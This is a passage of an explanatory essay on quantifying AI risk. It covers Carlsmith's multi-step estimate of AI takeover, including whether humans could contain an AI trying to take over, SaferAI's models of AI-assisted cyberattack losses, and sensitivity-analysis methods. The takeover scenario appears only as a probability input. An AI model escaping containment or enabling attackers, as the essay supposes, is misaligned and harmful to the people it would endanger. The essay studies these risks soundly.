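The economist replied that this argument was beside the point because decisions should be guided by the distribution, which any average hides. If the risk is probably either very low or very high, a plan designed for a medium risk may suit neither case. In a low-risk world, the economist suggested, governments could treat AI much as they treat natural pandemics, with light precautions and a large response if something goes wrong. In a high-risk world, they might give up much of AI's economic benefit to prevent disaster. Finding out which world we are in could therefore be very valuable.

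For example, an estate agent tells a homeowner that houses in the area have a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then explains that one careless electrician wired some of the houses, and that those have a 50% chance while the rest have a 1% chance. The average risk may still be 10%, but the owner now has a good reason to find out who wired the house before paying for expensive insurance or selling.

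This argument is sound as long as the spread describes facts that someone could discover. The economist used the simulations to look for such facts and concluded that the most useful question was whether humans could contain an AI system that was trying to take over. The containment step separated the low-risk simulations from the high-risk ones better than most other steps did. Self-described experts and the other respondents also disagreed mainly about this step, with experts giving about a 75% chance that containment would fail and non-experts about 50%.

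But the spread of survey answers doesn't necessarily show how much the risk varies across possible worlds. Suppose one respondent thinks survival depends on the equivalent of a coin toss in 2040, while another thinks controlling AI is either very easy or nearly impossible, and has no idea which. Both may answer 50%, although only the second thinks research could reveal which world we are in. A survey that collects single probabilities can't distinguish between them, and the simulation treats them identically.

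The commenter with the coins made a related point about what an intervention can change. A 10% risk can be split up in many ways:

- a 50% chance that the risk is 9.9% and a 50% chance that it is 10.1%
- a 50% chance that it is 1% and a 50% chance that it is 19%
- a 90% chance that it is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 99.1%

In the last case, the outcome is almost settled in either situation, so prevention seems nearly pointless unless it can affect which situation arises. For example, three quarters of experts might say that building safe AGI is almost impossibly hard, and a quarter that it is easy. They might disagree about a fact of nature, which no policy can alter. Or they might be predicting who will build AGI. Safety might be easy for a few well-funded developers and almost impossible for many poorly funded ones, in which case limiting who can build AGI would reduce the risk. The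 survey doesn't show which interpretation is right, so the wide spread of its answers isn't evidence that prevention has little value.

### More steps and more routes

All these calculations assume that catastrophe requires exactly six steps. In theory, the number of steps doesn't affect the estimate. An analyst can split a 40% step into one with a 50% probability and another with an 80% probability if the first happens, and the product is still 40%. In practice, people may estimate the second at 70% because they don't fully imagine that the first has already happened. The product then falls to 35%, although the risk hasn't changed.

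Carlsmith warns about this problem and about people's general reluctance to give very high probabilities, which lowers the estimate as the number of steps grows. He cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who calls it the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". Adding ten practically certain steps should barely change an estimate, but a cautious person who gives each one 90% cuts the estimate by 65%. One of the essay's readers drew six probabilities at random between 10% and 90%, thousands of times, and the average product was about 1.5%, so a six-step chain can give a reassuringly low estimate without containing any information about AI.

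Shorter chains, however, can hide how many things must happen for the conclusion to be true. Carlsmith therefore restated his argument with fewer steps, and in terms of things going well instead of badly, and tried to give consistent probabilities in each version. This can reveal contradictions, but someone who has already settled on an overall estimate can choose probabilities that make every version match it.

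The economist's structural check merged some of the six steps, leaving four. Very low risks became somewhat less common, but the geometric mean of odds hardly changed. That stability is less reassuring than it seems, because the ordinary geometric mean is the same for four merged steps as for six separate ones. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and the mean of a sum doesn't depend on how the terms are grouped or correlated. This is also why the geometric mean is 9% in every row of the two-step table. For small risks, odds and probabilities are almost equal, so the geometric mean of odds could hardly have changed either. The arithmetic mean would have been a better test, because it depends on the correlation between each person's answers to the steps, which merging preserves.

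The check also kept the assumption that a single failed step prevents the catastrophe. Carlsmith points out that this makes his 5% a lower bound. For example, someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity even without strong incentives. He would add perhaps one or two percentage points for such cases.

A simple correction shows how much these detours could matter. Let p be the probability of a step, and let q be the chance of catastrophe if the step fails, as a fraction of the chance if it happens. The step's factor in the product then changes from p to:

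p + (1 − p) × q

If catastrophe is half as likely without strong incentives as with them, the factor for that step rises from 80% to 90%. If it is a quarter as likely when safe systems are not much harder to build as when they are, the factor for that step rises from 40% to 55%. Together, these changes raise Carlsmith's estimate from 5.1% to 7.9%. The values of q used here, one half and one quarter, are invented, but setting them to zero, as a strict chain does, is also an assumption.

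Separate routes to catastrophe add to the total risk unless they always occur together. Positive dependence between routes lowers that total, as with the 18 risks in MIT's study, but positive dependence between the steps of a single route raises the probability that all of them happen.

The bias from cautious answers also reverses if an analyst treats safety, rather than disaster, as the outcome that requires every step to happen. Suppose that six safeguards all have to work, and cautious respondents give each a 50% chance. The estimated risk is then 98.4%, compared with 1.6% if disaster requires six things to go wrong, each with a 50% chance. One commenter expected that a survey built on such a model would have produced a far higher estimate than the essay's, and thought it would have been just as misleading.

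The economist agreed that uncertainty about the structure needed separate treatment, but had found only one suitable model, Carlsmith's, and ten reviews with their own probabilities for it. The commenter suggested building several models and taking a weighted average of their results. Since the models are rival descriptions of the same future, the arithmetic mean is the natural choice. Suppose an analyst gives 80% weight to a chain that implies a 5% risk, and 20% to a model with many routes that implies a 50% risk. The combined risk is 14%, and most of it comes from the model the analyst considers less likely.

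## What happens when benchmarks, incident data and expert judgement feed one model?

The six-step estimates in the previous section relied on judgement alone. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has built nine models of cyberattack risk that also use benchmark results and data on past attacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it. Each model covers one type of attack, such as email fraud by amateurs, ransomware attacks on small firms or espionage by a state. It estimates the yearly cost to victims, first without AI and then with AI systems of increasing ability.

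Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the models' exact numbers. The models are still worth studying closely because their results depend heavily on who supplied the estimates and on how wide and lopsided the estimated ranges were.

### Four factors and an annual loss

Every model multiplies four factors:

expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

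The change in a factor that comes from attackers' access to AI is its uplift. In this invented example, four modest uplifts triple the loss:

| | Without AI | With AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 50 | 60 | ×1.2 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 20 | 25 | ×1.25 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% | ×1.6 |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $250,000 | ×1.25 |
| Expected annual loss | $10 million | $30 million | ×3 |

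The chance that an attack succeeds is itself the product of the chances of its steps. An attack has up to 14 steps, and the model assumes that all of them have to succeed. Experts estimate the chance of each step assuming that the attacker has completed the one before. Six steps with a 61% chance each give an overall chance of about 5%, and raising each step to 66% gives about 8%.

### The baseline

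The values without AI come from news reports, government agencies, police, security companies and consultancies. Incident data enter the models through these values, with the gaps described earlier: attackers publicise only their successes, many victims keep quiet, and hardly anyone records failed attempts. Murray and colleagues found that sources often give widely different values for the same statistic.

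Missing data on failed attacks matter even if the number of successful attacks is known, because the success rate depends on both and limits how much uplift the model can show. A thousand attempts with a 5% success rate and a hundred attempts with a 50% success rate both produce 50 successful attacks and the same baseline loss. But the 5% rate could rise twentyfold, while the 50% rate can at most double.

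A cybersecurity specialist reviewed each baseline. To test whether a reviewer would notice bad values, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one model and rewrote the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single reviewer who knew that the model might contain false values. For one step, the original best guess was 50% and the false one was 85%. He suggested about 60%, perhaps because the false value had pulled his answer up. Using 60% instead of 50% would raise the expected loss by a fifth.

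### From benchmark results to uplift

SaferAI considered more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks and chose two. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. The researchers selected five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark. They then asked experts to imagine an AI system that could reliably solve a given task but no harder ones, and to estimate each factor for attackers with full access to that system.

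This question assumes that the tasks can be ranked in a single order of difficulty. For Cybench, the order comes from how quickly the fastest human team solved each task. BountyBench has no reliable measure of this kind, so SaferAI had an AI model rank the tasks in four ways and combined the rankings. Real AI systems sometimes solve a hard task and fail an easier one, so their positions on either scale are approximate.

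Murray and colleagues used two points on these scales for most of their results. "State of the art" means the best results available in October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of Cybench and the best agent solved 12.5% of BountyBench. "Saturated" means an AI system that can reliably solve every task in both benchmarks.

Some factors have little to do with either benchmark. Email fraud by amateurs showed the largest uplift at the state-of-the-art level, yet neither benchmark tests how well an AI system writes deceptive emails. The estimators cited AI's known ability to personalise emails and collect information about targets. They may well be right, but this is general knowledge about AI, not something the benchmarks measured.

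SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. They estimated only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. Each expert had to provide 50 sets of estimates, one for each of the scenario's ten factors at each of five ability levels. They did this twice, with a discussion in between. The process took eight weeks and cost about $10,000. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI instructed an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer in the roles of five different specialists, and one human specialist checked the answers for implausible values.

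### From ranges to a distribution

For each value, experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in that range. An expert whose best guess is far from the group's average has reason to give a wide range. Murray and colleagues found that the correlation between this distance and the width of the range varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. Some experts were therefore probably overconfident or underconfident, although the group's average could also be wrong.

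The simulation needs a full distribution for every answer. For probabilities, SaferAI fitted beta distributions, which lie between 0 and 1 and can be skewed in either direction. The expert's best guess becomes the peak, which can differ from the mean. A beta distribution with parameters 2 and 5, for example, has its peak at 20% and its mean at 29%.

For numbers of attackers, numbers of attempts and amounts of damage, SaferAI used the PERT distribution, a rescaled beta distribution between a lower limit a and an upper limit b. With its peak at m, its mean is:

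mean = (a + 4m + b)/6

If the best guess is 100 attackers, the mean is 233 with fitted limits of 0 and 1,000, but 100 with limits of 50 and 150. The expected loss can therefore depend as much on the highest plausible value as on the best guess. If attackers, attempts and damage each had limits of 0 and 10 times the best guess, and varied independently, the mean of their product would be almost 13 times the product of the best guesses.

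The simulation then picks one expert at random, draws every factor from that expert's distributions, multiplies the results and repeats this many times. Some experts give high answers throughout, and this method preserves that tendency. The survey in the previous section lost it by mixing different people's answers. But the simulation draws each of the expert's factors independently. An expert who doubts whether AI helps criminals at all will be unsure about every factor for the same reason, and the simulation treats those doubts as unrelated.

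Each expert is equally likely to be selected, so the overall expected loss is the arithmetic mean of the experts' expected losses, and a few high answers can dominate it. In the human panel's results, the mean lies above the middle half of the distribution. SaferAI's report expresses uplift as a ratio of means, while its later online summary shows medians for the same scenario, so the two aren't directly comparable.

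### Human and simulated experts

For ransomware attacks on small firms, SaferAI could compare the two kinds of expert directly. The human experts' answers implied a far larger increase in losses at both ability levels, sometimes more than ten times as large.

The two groups nearly agreed on probabilities, with the simulated experts' estimates within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. The simulated estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. These differences in quantities can easily explain the gap. If the simulated estimates for attackers, attempts and damage were each 54% lower, their product would be ten times smaller, whereas lowering the probabilities of six steps by 6% each would reduce the overall chance of success by only 31%.

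SaferAI concluded that the simulated experts resembled the more cautious human ones, so the results for the other eight scenarios may be too low. Human experts can also be wrong. One gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account, and another gave the same answer for a factor at all five ability levels. The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower uplift for a harder task than for an easier one, although they had been told that an AI system able to do the harder task could also do the easier ones.

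*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tested simulated panels more widely. Fritz also co-wrote SaferAI's report. In the first test, panels predicted how well an AI agent had done on a cybersecurity benchmark, given the results of other agents. Panels based on two leading AI models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average across three benchmarks. Predicting the mean of the other results gave errors of 12 to 20 points. The panels lost most of their accuracy when the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, so the panels had relied on relevant knowledge, not just on patterns in the numbers.

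These results are good, but the questions were fairly easy because the panels saw closely related scores. By contrast, nobody has measured how many more criminals would attempt ransomware attacks if they had better AI. The panels' ranges were less reliable than their best guesses, and contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

Lorenz and Fritz then repeated SaferAI's survey of human experts with their own simulated panels. Again, the estimates were close to the human medians for probabilities and further away for counts. But this time the Claude Opus 4.1 panel gave higher counts than the humans at the upper ability levels, while the GPT-5.1 panel stayed closer to them. SaferAI's simulated panel had given lower estimates than the humans, so no standard correction would bring simulated estimates into line with human ones.

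Answers varied less between roles than between AI models. In the first round, different roles played by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task, while the same role played by different models differed by 4.8. After the panel discussed its answers, these differences were 0.5 and 4.4. Five roles played by one model are therefore much like five experts who have read the same papers, and their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

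One large discrepancy came from the wording of a question about ransoms. The briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. The question was about how much victims pay when they do pay, but four of the five members of each simulated panel multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median at every ability level.

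Starting from the product makes the estimate 70% too low. Murray and colleagues reported the same figure as the largest shortfall for their simulated experts. The same misreading may have affected SaferAI's panel, though the match between the two figures could be a coincidence.

Agreement with human experts is also an imperfect test. In an earlier SaferAI study about writing malware, two human panels differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1 differed from one panel by only 5 points, so it must have disagreed with the other, and nobody knows which panel was closer to the truth.

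### When AI appears to reduce losses

At the state-of-the-art level, AI raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. The expected loss fell in the other two, espionage by a state and ransomware attacks on large firms. Simulated experts supplied the estimates for both of these scenarios.

The simulated experts expected AI tools to mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, which partly explains the predicted reduction in loss. A 5% fall in each of ten factors would cut the loss by 40%. But skilled attackers can stop using a tool that gets in their way, as the simulated experts partly acknowledged, so a large and lasting reduction is hard to believe.

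The other cause is that the simulated experts' ranges were often much narrower and more symmetric than the baseline ranges they had seen. For a skewed quantity, this lowers the mean even if the typical value stays the same.

A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a normal distribution, shows how strong the effect can be. If 90% of the probability lies between the median divided by k and the median multiplied by k, then:

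σ = ln(k)/1.645

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

If the range extends a factor of 10 either side of the median, σ is 1.40 and the mean is 2.7 times the median. Narrowing the range to a factor of 3 reduces σ to 0.67 and the mean to 1.25 times the median. The mean therefore falls by 53% if the median stays the same, and the median would have to more than double to offset this. If the ranges for attackers, attempts and damage all narrowed in this way and the three were independent, the expected loss would fall by 90%.

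SaferAI's PERT distributions behave similarly. In the earlier example, the narrower limits reduced the mean number of attackers from 233 to 100, although the best guess was 100 in both cases.

This also affects scenarios in which the total rose. In the models of data theft, the sale of stolen logins and attacks that overload websites, at least one factor fell for the same reasons, but increases in others outweighed the drop. The true uplift in those scenarios may be larger than the models show.

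Someone who doesn't know how many criminal groups exist today won't know any better after learning that they use AI, so the range shouldn't narrow unless AI makes attacks more predictable. One remedy would be to ask experts for the change relative to the baseline and multiply every baseline draw by it. If AI attracted 20% more attackers, the mean would rise by 20%, however uncertain the baseline was.

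The human experts' distributions changed in the opposite direction. Their upper tails grew heavier as the imagined AI systems became more capable, which raises the mean. Some of the large uplift they estimated may therefore come from greater uncertainty about future AI rather than higher best guesses. Greater uncertainty is a legitimate reason for a higher expected loss, but a reader who sees only the ratio of the means can't distinguish it from higher best guesses.

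Murray and colleagues also calculated how much each factor contributed to the change in each scenario, comparing the logarithms of the uplifts because the factors multiply. In the invented example at the start of this section, the chance of success accounts for 43% of the increase, attempts and damage for 20% each, and the number of attackers for 17%. No single factor was the main driver across the nine scenarios, and the number of attempts was never the largest contributor. These percentages don't show the size of the change, so they can be the same whether AI triples the loss or raises it by 3%.

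### What the models leave out

SaferAI simplified the models to keep the number of estimates manageable. For several of these simplifications, the likely direction of the error is clear:

| Simplification | Likely effect on estimated loss with AI |
|---|---|
| A higher chance of success doesn't attract more attackers | Too low |
| Attackers have no routes to success outside the model | Too low |
| Extreme damage has little weight | Too low |
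| Defenders don't respond to AI-assisted attacks | Too high |
| All attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system | Too high |

Murray and colleagues point out that more people would probably attempt an attack if it succeeded more often. Treating the number of attackers and the success rate as unrelated makes the average of their product too low, as with the dependent steps in the previous section.

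Leaving out other routes to success lowers the estimated loss, but it can exaggerate the uplift, meaning the ratio of the chance of success with AI to the chance without it. If AI raises the chance of success along the modelled route from 2% to 6%, the estimated uplift is threefold. But if other routes add 2 percentage points both with and without AI, the overall chance rises from 4% to 8%, and the uplift is only twofold.

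Extreme damage is probably the most serious omission. If one successful attack in a thousand costs $1 billion, this alone adds $1 million to the average damage per attack, five times the $200,000 in the earlier example. Experts thinking of a typical attack may leave out such losses, and a PERT distribution assigns zero probability to damage above its upper limit. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme cases separately.

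The models' ranges describe uncertainty about the average yearly loss, but they can also be mistaken for a forecast of how bad a single year could get. An average of $10 million a year could come from steady losses of that size or from one $1 billion disaster a century, and someone deciding how much insurance to buy would need to know which.

On the other hand, the models may overstate risk because they assume that defences stay as they are and that attackers can get around any safeguards built into AI systems. SaferAI makes the first assumption because it expects attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders do. Both assumptions are defensible, but they become less so if AI companies restrict access to their most capable systems or defenders use those systems to find flaws first. Without estimates of the size of these errors, it isn't possible to tell whether the totals are too high or too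 low overall.

### Asking for the outcome directly

When SaferAI presented the models on an online forum in 2026, one commenter doubted that multiplying factors improved on a simpler method, in which analysts describe a new AI system to cybersecurity experts in detail and ask them for the yearly damage they expect. Experts who think about the whole outcome can take into account effects that a chain of fixed factors leaves out, such as profitable attacks attracting imitators, victims improving their defences, and governments possibly stepping in if losses grow too large.

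SaferAI replied that its experts found narrow questions easier to reason about. It also cited a textbook on expert elicitation that refers to three older studies in which breaking a question down gave better estimates. It conceded that multiplying the answers might undo any gain from asking narrow questions. Statistical methods could link the factors, but experts would then also have to estimate how strong the links are. SaferAI's main argument was that a single figure for total damage wouldn't show where the risk comes from, so it couldn't help anyone decide which defences to strengthen.

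SaferAI also said that experts agree more readily on narrow questions. The commenter thought this was a poor argument, because experts who agree on every step but not on the total must disagree about how the steps combine, and using the organisers' formula hides that disagreement. SaferAI answered that experts asked about the total may be imagining different scenarios, so their answers differ even though they don't disagree about any one scenario.

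Both explanations are plausible, and asking the same experts to estimate both the total and the individual factors would help to distinguish them. If an expert's direct estimate of the total is five times the product of their factor estimates, either the model omits something the expert considers important or the expert's answers are inconsistent, and a follow-up question could establish which. SaferAI said it would like to use direct estimates as a check in this way, but had so far lacked the time and money.

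*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the research organisation GovAI, combines the two approaches. A worm is a malicious program that spreads between computers on its own. GovAI's model separates attackers' ability, their willingness to attack and the resulting damage, but in a pilot survey, cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters also answered questions about the outcomes themselves. The questions were about a scenario in which AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to write the rare kind of code that lets a worm spread through widely used software without anyone clicking on anything.

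In that world, the median estimated probability that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage during 2026 was roughly three times as high. The median expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. Asking about a $10 billion event draws attention to the extreme cases that SaferAI's models probably underestimate. However, the sample was small, and GovAI more cautiously puts the additional damage at billions of dollars a year, although even a doubling from $10 billion to $20 billion would add $10 billion.

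The tripling is also conditional on AI providing this ability. If the chance of that were 20%, the overall probability of a $10 billion worm would be 1.4 times as high as without the ability (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1).

### How one requirement moves a forecast

Forecasts of AI progress also combine benchmark results with judgement, and a single judgement can change the forecast date. The AI Futures model extends the trend in METR's time horizons, and its makers have to decide how long a horizon AI would need before it could take over coding work. They once cut this requirement from three years to one, which helped bring a median date forward.

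Dividing the required horizon by three removes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, doublings. At roughly 130 days per doubling, the rate in METR's data since 2023, the date moves about seven months earlier, even if no AI system has performed better than expected.

The shape of the trend can matter more. An earlier version of the model supported *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in 2025 about AI overtaking humans. In one variant, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes d days, the total time for n doublings is:

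d × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 10d × (1 − 0.9^n)

The total never exceeds 10d, however large n becomes. If the first doubling takes 130 days, the horizon becomes infinite after 1,300 days, or about three and a half years.

A pseudonymous critic objected in June 2025 that this assumption largely determined the forecast, whatever the current time horizon was. The formula supports the objection. A horizon of about 2,000 hours, or one working year, is 11 doublings away from one hour and takes about 890 days to reach. From 16 hours, it is 7 doublings away and still takes about 680 days. A sixteenfold difference in the measured horizon therefore changes the date by only seven months, compared with 17 months if the doubling time stayed constant.

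The model's makers accepted some of the criticism and revised the model, but defended accelerating growth. An AI system that could do every task a human can, however long, would have no upper limit to its time horizon, so if one is ever built, the horizon must become infinite at some date. This is a reason to expect the trend to bend upwards eventually, but it doesn't establish that the bend has already begun, or that each doubling should take 10% less time than the one before, rather than 2% less. At 2%, the first 11 doublings would take about 1,300 days, over a year longer than at 10%.

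## Which checks reveal what a figure depends on?

Most checks in earlier sections changed one assumption and recalculated the figure. This is the simplest kind of sensitivity analysis, and it can miss important effects. Other methods change several assumptions at once, leave out some of the data, or measure how much each input contributes to the total uncertainty.

A small model can show how the methods differ. It has the same central values as the invented cyberattack example in the previous section, with attackers and attempts merged into one input:

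annual loss = attacks × chance of success × damage per success

The analyst treats the three inputs as independent and gives each a lognormal distribution. Their logarithms have standard deviations of 0.5 for attacks, 0.7 for success and 1.4 for damage.

| Input | Median | 90% range | Loss if only this input varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks per year | 1,000 | 440 to 2,280 | $4.4 million to $23 million |
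| Chance of success | 5% | 1.6% to 16% | $3.2 million to $32 million |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $20,000 to $2 million | $1 million to $100 million |

If all three vary, the loss has a median of $10 million, a mean of $39 million and a 90% range from $0.7 million to $149 million.

### One input at a time

The table's last column shows the results of a one-at-a-time analysis. The analyst keeps two inputs at their central values, moves the third to the bottom and top of its range, and records the loss. The method takes few calculations, and the cause of each change is clear because only one input moved. Here it correctly shows that damage is the most important source of uncertainty.

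Changing one input at a time misses interactions between inputs. Raising the three inputs to the top of their ranges one at a time adds $13 million, $22 million and $90 million, or about $124 million in total. Raising all three together adds $710 million, because extra attacks cost more when each one is more likely to succeed and does more damage.

An interaction can even hide an input's effect completely. Suppose a bank has two safeguards, and either one is enough to stop an attack. Switching them off one at a time changes nothing, so neither appears to matter, but with both off, every attack gets through.

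Changing one input at a time misses a larger share of the possible combinations as the number of inputs grows. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, picture all combinations of input values as a cube with the central values in the middle. Changing one input at a time only reaches points within a sphere that fits inside the cube, so it never reaches the corners. The sphere fills about half of the cube with three inputs, but only 0.25% with ten. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010) had introduced this geometric argument, which was meant to settle the matter.

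One-at-a-time analysis is somewhat less misleading than the argument implies when inputs are independent and extreme values are rare. In the loss model, all three inputs exceed the top of their 90% ranges once in 8,000 draws. If they always moved together, this would happen once in 20 draws. One-at-a-time analysis is therefore most misleading when inputs interact and tend to be high together, as they may in models of AI risk.

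### Sweeping over a grid

A grid sweep runs the model on every combination of several values for each assumption. With low, middle and high values for each of its three inputs, the loss model needs 27 runs, and the results range from $0.14 million to $720 million. The sweep reveals interactions between inputs because it includes combinations in which several inputs are at their extremes at once.

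The grid doesn't show how likely the results are, because it counts an extreme value as often as a central one. Seven of the 27 runs, or 26%, give a loss above $50 million, but the probability of such a loss under the analyst's distributions is only 16%. Grids also grow quickly. Ten assumptions with five values each require almost 10 million runs, which would take about 16 weeks at one second per run.

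Sweeps are useful for capability indices because the weights are a matter of choice. In the earlier example with three tests, model A led model B by less than one point with equal weights. Model A leads in 47% of all possible weightings, and in 53% of those that give every test a weight of at least 25%. The two models are practically tied, and the limits on the weights determine which one leads more often.

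The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), recommends varying all such choices together, using random draws instead of a full grid. Its example is the Technology Achievement Index, which ranks countries on eight indicators such as patents and internet access. Each run of the simulation randomly selects:

- which indicator to leave out, if any
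- how to put the indicators on a common scale
- how to combine them: an ordinary average, a geometric mean or a method based on comparing countries in pairs
- which of three weighting methods to use
- which of 20 experts' weights to apply, if the weighting method needs them

The 23 countries in the main test shifted from their published ranks by an average of almost three places. Even with all the indicators weighted equally, South Korea ranked 5th with an ordinary average, 9th with pairwise comparison and 16th with a geometric mean. The ranking became much more stable after the analysts settled on an ordinary average. An index's makers therefore gain more from first agreeing on how to combine the scores than from refining the weights.

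A sweep can also change how readers interpret a favourable verdict. The JRC audits indices at their developers' request. JRC (2017) judged one country index, the CRI, to be reliable and statistically coherent, but only a third of the country ranks were robust to the kind of choices a sweep varies.

### Leaving something out

Another check removes one benchmark, expert or data source at a time and recalculates the figure. This identifies results that depend on a single item, such as the time horizon that fell sharply without METR's public tasks. For the five experts whose answers averaged 12.6%, removing the one who answered 50% lowers the mean to 3.3%, while removing any other expert raises it to between 13.3% and 15.8%.

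Removing one item at a time can understate the influence of two similar items. If a sixth expert had also answered 50%, the mean would be 18.9%. Leaving out one of the 50% answers would lower it only to 12.6%, but leaving out both would lower it to 3.3%, so it helps to remove whole groups too, such as all benchmarks from one developer or all experts from one research community.

Removing items can also show that they are redundant. When the OECD analysts dropped telephones and electricity from the technology index, 18 of the 23 countries kept their ranks and the other five moved by at most two places. But removing items cannot reveal an error shared by all those that remain, such as the bias towards mathematics and reasoning that Ho and colleagues suspected in their benchmarks.

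### How wrong must an assumption be?

A tipping-point analysis starts with a conclusion and finds the assumptions that would reverse it. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and prevents half of the losses in the model. It is worth buying if the expected loss is above $20 million, and the model's estimate is $39 million.

The median of one input would have to be 48% lower to reverse this conclusion. Narrower ranges for attacks or success couldn't reverse it, because the expected loss would still be $34 million if the analyst knew there would be exactly 1,000 attacks, or $30 million if the analyst instead knew that the chance of success was exactly 5%. But a narrower range for damage could. That range now extends a factor of 10 either side of the median, and the safeguard would no longer be worth its cost if that factor were below about 3.75. Someone who doubts the conclusion should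 therefore look first at the evidence for very costly attacks.

Testing assumptions one at a time can still make a conclusion look more robust than it is. Lowering any one of the three medians by 20% doesn't come close to reversing the conclusion here, but lowering all three by that much does, because the expected loss falls to just under $20 million.

The method is especially useful when nobody can measure the uncertain quantity. The AI Incident Database's count rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025, so the true number of incidents fell only if the share reaching the database rose by more than 55%, for example from 20% to over 31%. This tipping point gives people who know the database a specific question to discuss, though it doesn't show how likely such a change is.

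### Changing the prior

In a Bayesian analysis, the simplest test is to repeat the calculation with a different prior, as in the earlier example of three years without an incident. The difficulty is deciding which priors to try. *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues, 2021) proposes raising the prior to a power α close to 1, a standard change that works for most priors. A power above 1 strengthens the prior, and a power below 1 weakens it. Raising a normal prior to the power α divides its standard deviation by √α.

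They then raise the likelihood, the part of the calculation that comes from the data, to a power as well. Doubling that power has roughly the effect of observing all the data twice. Neither change requires refitting the model, because the computer can reweight the random draws it has already made. When the prior p(θ) is raised to the power α, each draw gets a weight of p(θ)^(α − 1).

Comparing the two tests helps to explain why a result is sensitive:

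| Changes with the prior? | Changes with the likelihood? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The data determine the result |
| Yes | Yes | The prior and the data conflict |
| Yes | Hardly | The data contain little information compared with the prior |

One of their examples resembles the problem of rare AI failures. Earlier research suggests that an event happens about once in 1,000 cases, and 100 new cases contain none. If the analyst expresses the earlier research as a beta distribution with parameters 2 and 1,998, the estimated rate after the new cases is 0.95 per 1,000. Raising the prior to the power 2 changes the estimate to 0.73, and raising it to the power 0.5 changes it to 1.36. The same changes to the likelihood give 0.91 and 0.98. The estimate therefore depends mostly on the prior.

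The test can also find mistakes in priors that look harmless. Kallioinen and colleagues predicted people's body fat from 13 measurements and gave every measurement's coefficient the same prior, centred on zero. Their sensitivity measure, which has a warning level of 0.05, reached 0.12 for wrist size but no more than 0.03 for the other measurements. Wrists vary much less than waists, so wrist size needs a larger coefficient, which the prior had pulled towards zero. After they adjusted each prior to its measurement's spread, the wrist coefficient changed from −1.45 to −1.86.

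Power-scaling can't move a prior's centre without changing its shape, so it may miss a prior centred on the wrong value. It also leaves a flat prior unchanged, even though a flat prior can strongly affect an estimate based on few data. In hierarchical models, strengthening the likelihood is like adding observations within each group, not adding groups, so for a benchmark with only three subject areas, the test can't show how a fourth would change the estimate. Kallioinen and colleagues caution against adjusting priors until the warnings disappear. It may be appropriate for a prior based on real knowledge to influence the result.

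### Dividing up the variance

Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, measure how much of the variance in a result comes from each input while all the others also vary. For a result Y and an input X, the first-order index is:

S = Var(E[Y | X])/Var(Y)

To calculate the first-order index, the analyst fixes input X at one value, averages the output Y over all the other inputs and repeats this for many values of X. The variance of those averages, divided by the total variance of Y, is the share that X explains by itself. The total index also counts X's interactions with other inputs. To calculate it, the analyst fixes every input except X, measures the variance that remains in Y, averages this over many settings of the fixed inputs and divides by the total variance.

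The calculation is easy for the logarithm of the loss, because the logarithm of a product is a sum and the variances of independent inputs add up:

0.5² + 0.7² + 1.4² = 0.25 + 0.49 + 1.96 = 2.70

Damage accounts for 73% (1.96/2.70), success for 18% and attacks for 9%. *Quantile based global sensitivity measures* (Kucherenko and Song, 2016) gives the general formula for sums of independent normal inputs.

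These shares indicate where better information would help most. The 90% range for the loss runs from one-fifteenth of the median to 15 times the median. Learning the true damage per attack would reduce that factor of 15 to about 4, while learning the true number of attacks would only reduce it to 13. The shares don't show which input would be the best target for prevention, since halving any one of the three halves the loss.

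They also depend on the scale of the result. Measured in dollars instead of logarithms, the same model gives very different indices:

| Input | Log loss | Dollars, alone | Dollars, with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 9% | 2% | 24% |
| Success | 18% | 5% | 42% |
| Damage | 73% | 44% | 92% |

In dollars, the inputs acting alone explain only about half of the variance, and interactions between them explain the rest. The last column adds up to more than 100% because an interaction counts towards every input involved in it.

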